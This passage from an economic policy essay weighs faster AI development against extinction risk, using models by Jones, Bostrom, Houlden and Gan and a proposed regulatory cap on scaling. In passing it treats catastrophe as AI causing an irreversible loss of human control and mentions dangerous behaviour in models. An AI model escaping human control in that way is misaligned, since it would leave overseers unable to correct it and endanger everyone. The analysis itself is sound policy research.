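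Giving future people more weight could raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich, assuming a risk aversion of 2. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. But if the AI also halves death rates, the same extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is because longer lives benefit every later generation and allow more people to be alive at once, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare counts these gains.

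This second result assumes that a larger population is valuable for its own sake, that the birth rate stays the same, and that medicine would never halve death rates without AI. Someone who doubted any of these assumptions would be closer to the 3%. Concern for future generations therefore doesn't settle the question, although campaigners for restraint often appeal to it.

In these models, poorer people should accept more risk because extra consumption matters more to them. By Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much. If AI brought 10% growth and a 2% annual risk of death, the average American should refuse it, because the risk would be equivalent to losing 12% of a year's consumption (2% of six years). The poorer person should accept it, because the equivalent loss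 would be only 5%.

So a dollar mattering more to the poor supports both sides. It means that lobbying gives too much weight to what rich people would gain from speed, but also that poor people might gain the most from speed. But the models assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If AI's gains went mainly to shareholders, poor people would bear the risk without the growth that makes it worth taking.

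### What it would take to settle the question

The choice for American policy in late 2026 is roughly between the present pace and one that compulsory testing would slow by weeks or months. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives a rough idea of how many deaths such a delay could cause. That is about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If AI would end all these deaths, and a year's delay now put that off by a year, the delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by at least about 0.75 percentage points. For a three-month delay, the figure is about 0.19 points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, these figures fall to 0.075 and 0.019.

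Bostrom's tables convert 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. Most deaths come late in life, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the tables imply.

If the risk is 0.38%, as the forecasters estimate, a year's delay would not be worthwhile by this measure even if it removed all the risk, but a three-month delay would be if it removed half. If the risk is 10%, removing a tenth of it would more than justify a year's delay. These calculations leave out economic growth, which favours speed, and the interests of future people, which could favour either side.

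Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, takes growth into account when he adds a six-month pause to Jones's model. He assumes that AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that the pause would cut that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause lowered total welfare in most cases, by up to about 0.4%. It raised welfare, by up to 3.3%, only when risk aversion was fairly low and people either gave the future a lot of weight or got the larger cut in risk. A short pause might therefore do slight harm or considerable good, depending on how much safer it made AI.

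Gan calls the productivity of safety research the "one number that nobody knows". In his example, a company that developed AI at full speed for 18 months would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. A paced plan that reached each stage at most a year late would cut the risk to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss from the delay is fairly small because computing power grows about fourfold in a year. A company that starts a year late can follow the original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

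These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements about danger and safety research, so they illustrate how pacing works rather than estimate its effect. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could finish within the extra year while keeping the monthly risk below his limit. Bostrom similarly finds that waiting mostly results in more deaths if safety research achieves very little, and that a short wait is enough if it achieves a great deal.

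| What one would need to know | What exists |
|---|---|
| How much slower people who say "too fast" want AI to go | No poll |
| The chance of catastrophe at the present pace | Expert guesses from below 0.01% to above 95% |
| How much risk a year of safety research removes | No measurement |
| How soon a rival would catch up | One group's judgement of about a year |
| How much growth and medicine AI will bring | Assumptions, such as growth of 5% to 40% a year |
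| Risk aversion | Estimates from people's financial choices, mostly between 0.7 and 2, but none for extinction |
| The value of a year of life | Fairly good American estimates, around six years of consumption |
| How much future people count | A moral judgement |

Better polling could answer the question about pace within weeks. Researchers could also measure how much a few months of safety work reduces dangerous behaviour in existing models, though the results might not carry over to far more capable ones. The chance of a catastrophe is harder to estimate because there is no record of past cases. Research cannot settle how much future people should count.

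Some policies make sense even without a precise answer to this question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce this risk would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. His simplest argument is that if a person's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000, which is more than a year's national income per head. Spending on safety could lower the danger at any given pace, so people who disagree about speed could still support it.

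Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest a rule for choosing the pace under this kind of uncertainty. The regulator caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, and raises or holds the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how far its interests differ from society's. But they assume that the regulator always wants what is best for society and that nobody lobbies it over the cap. In practice, companies would have a strong reason to influence both the cap and the evidence used to decide whether to raise it.
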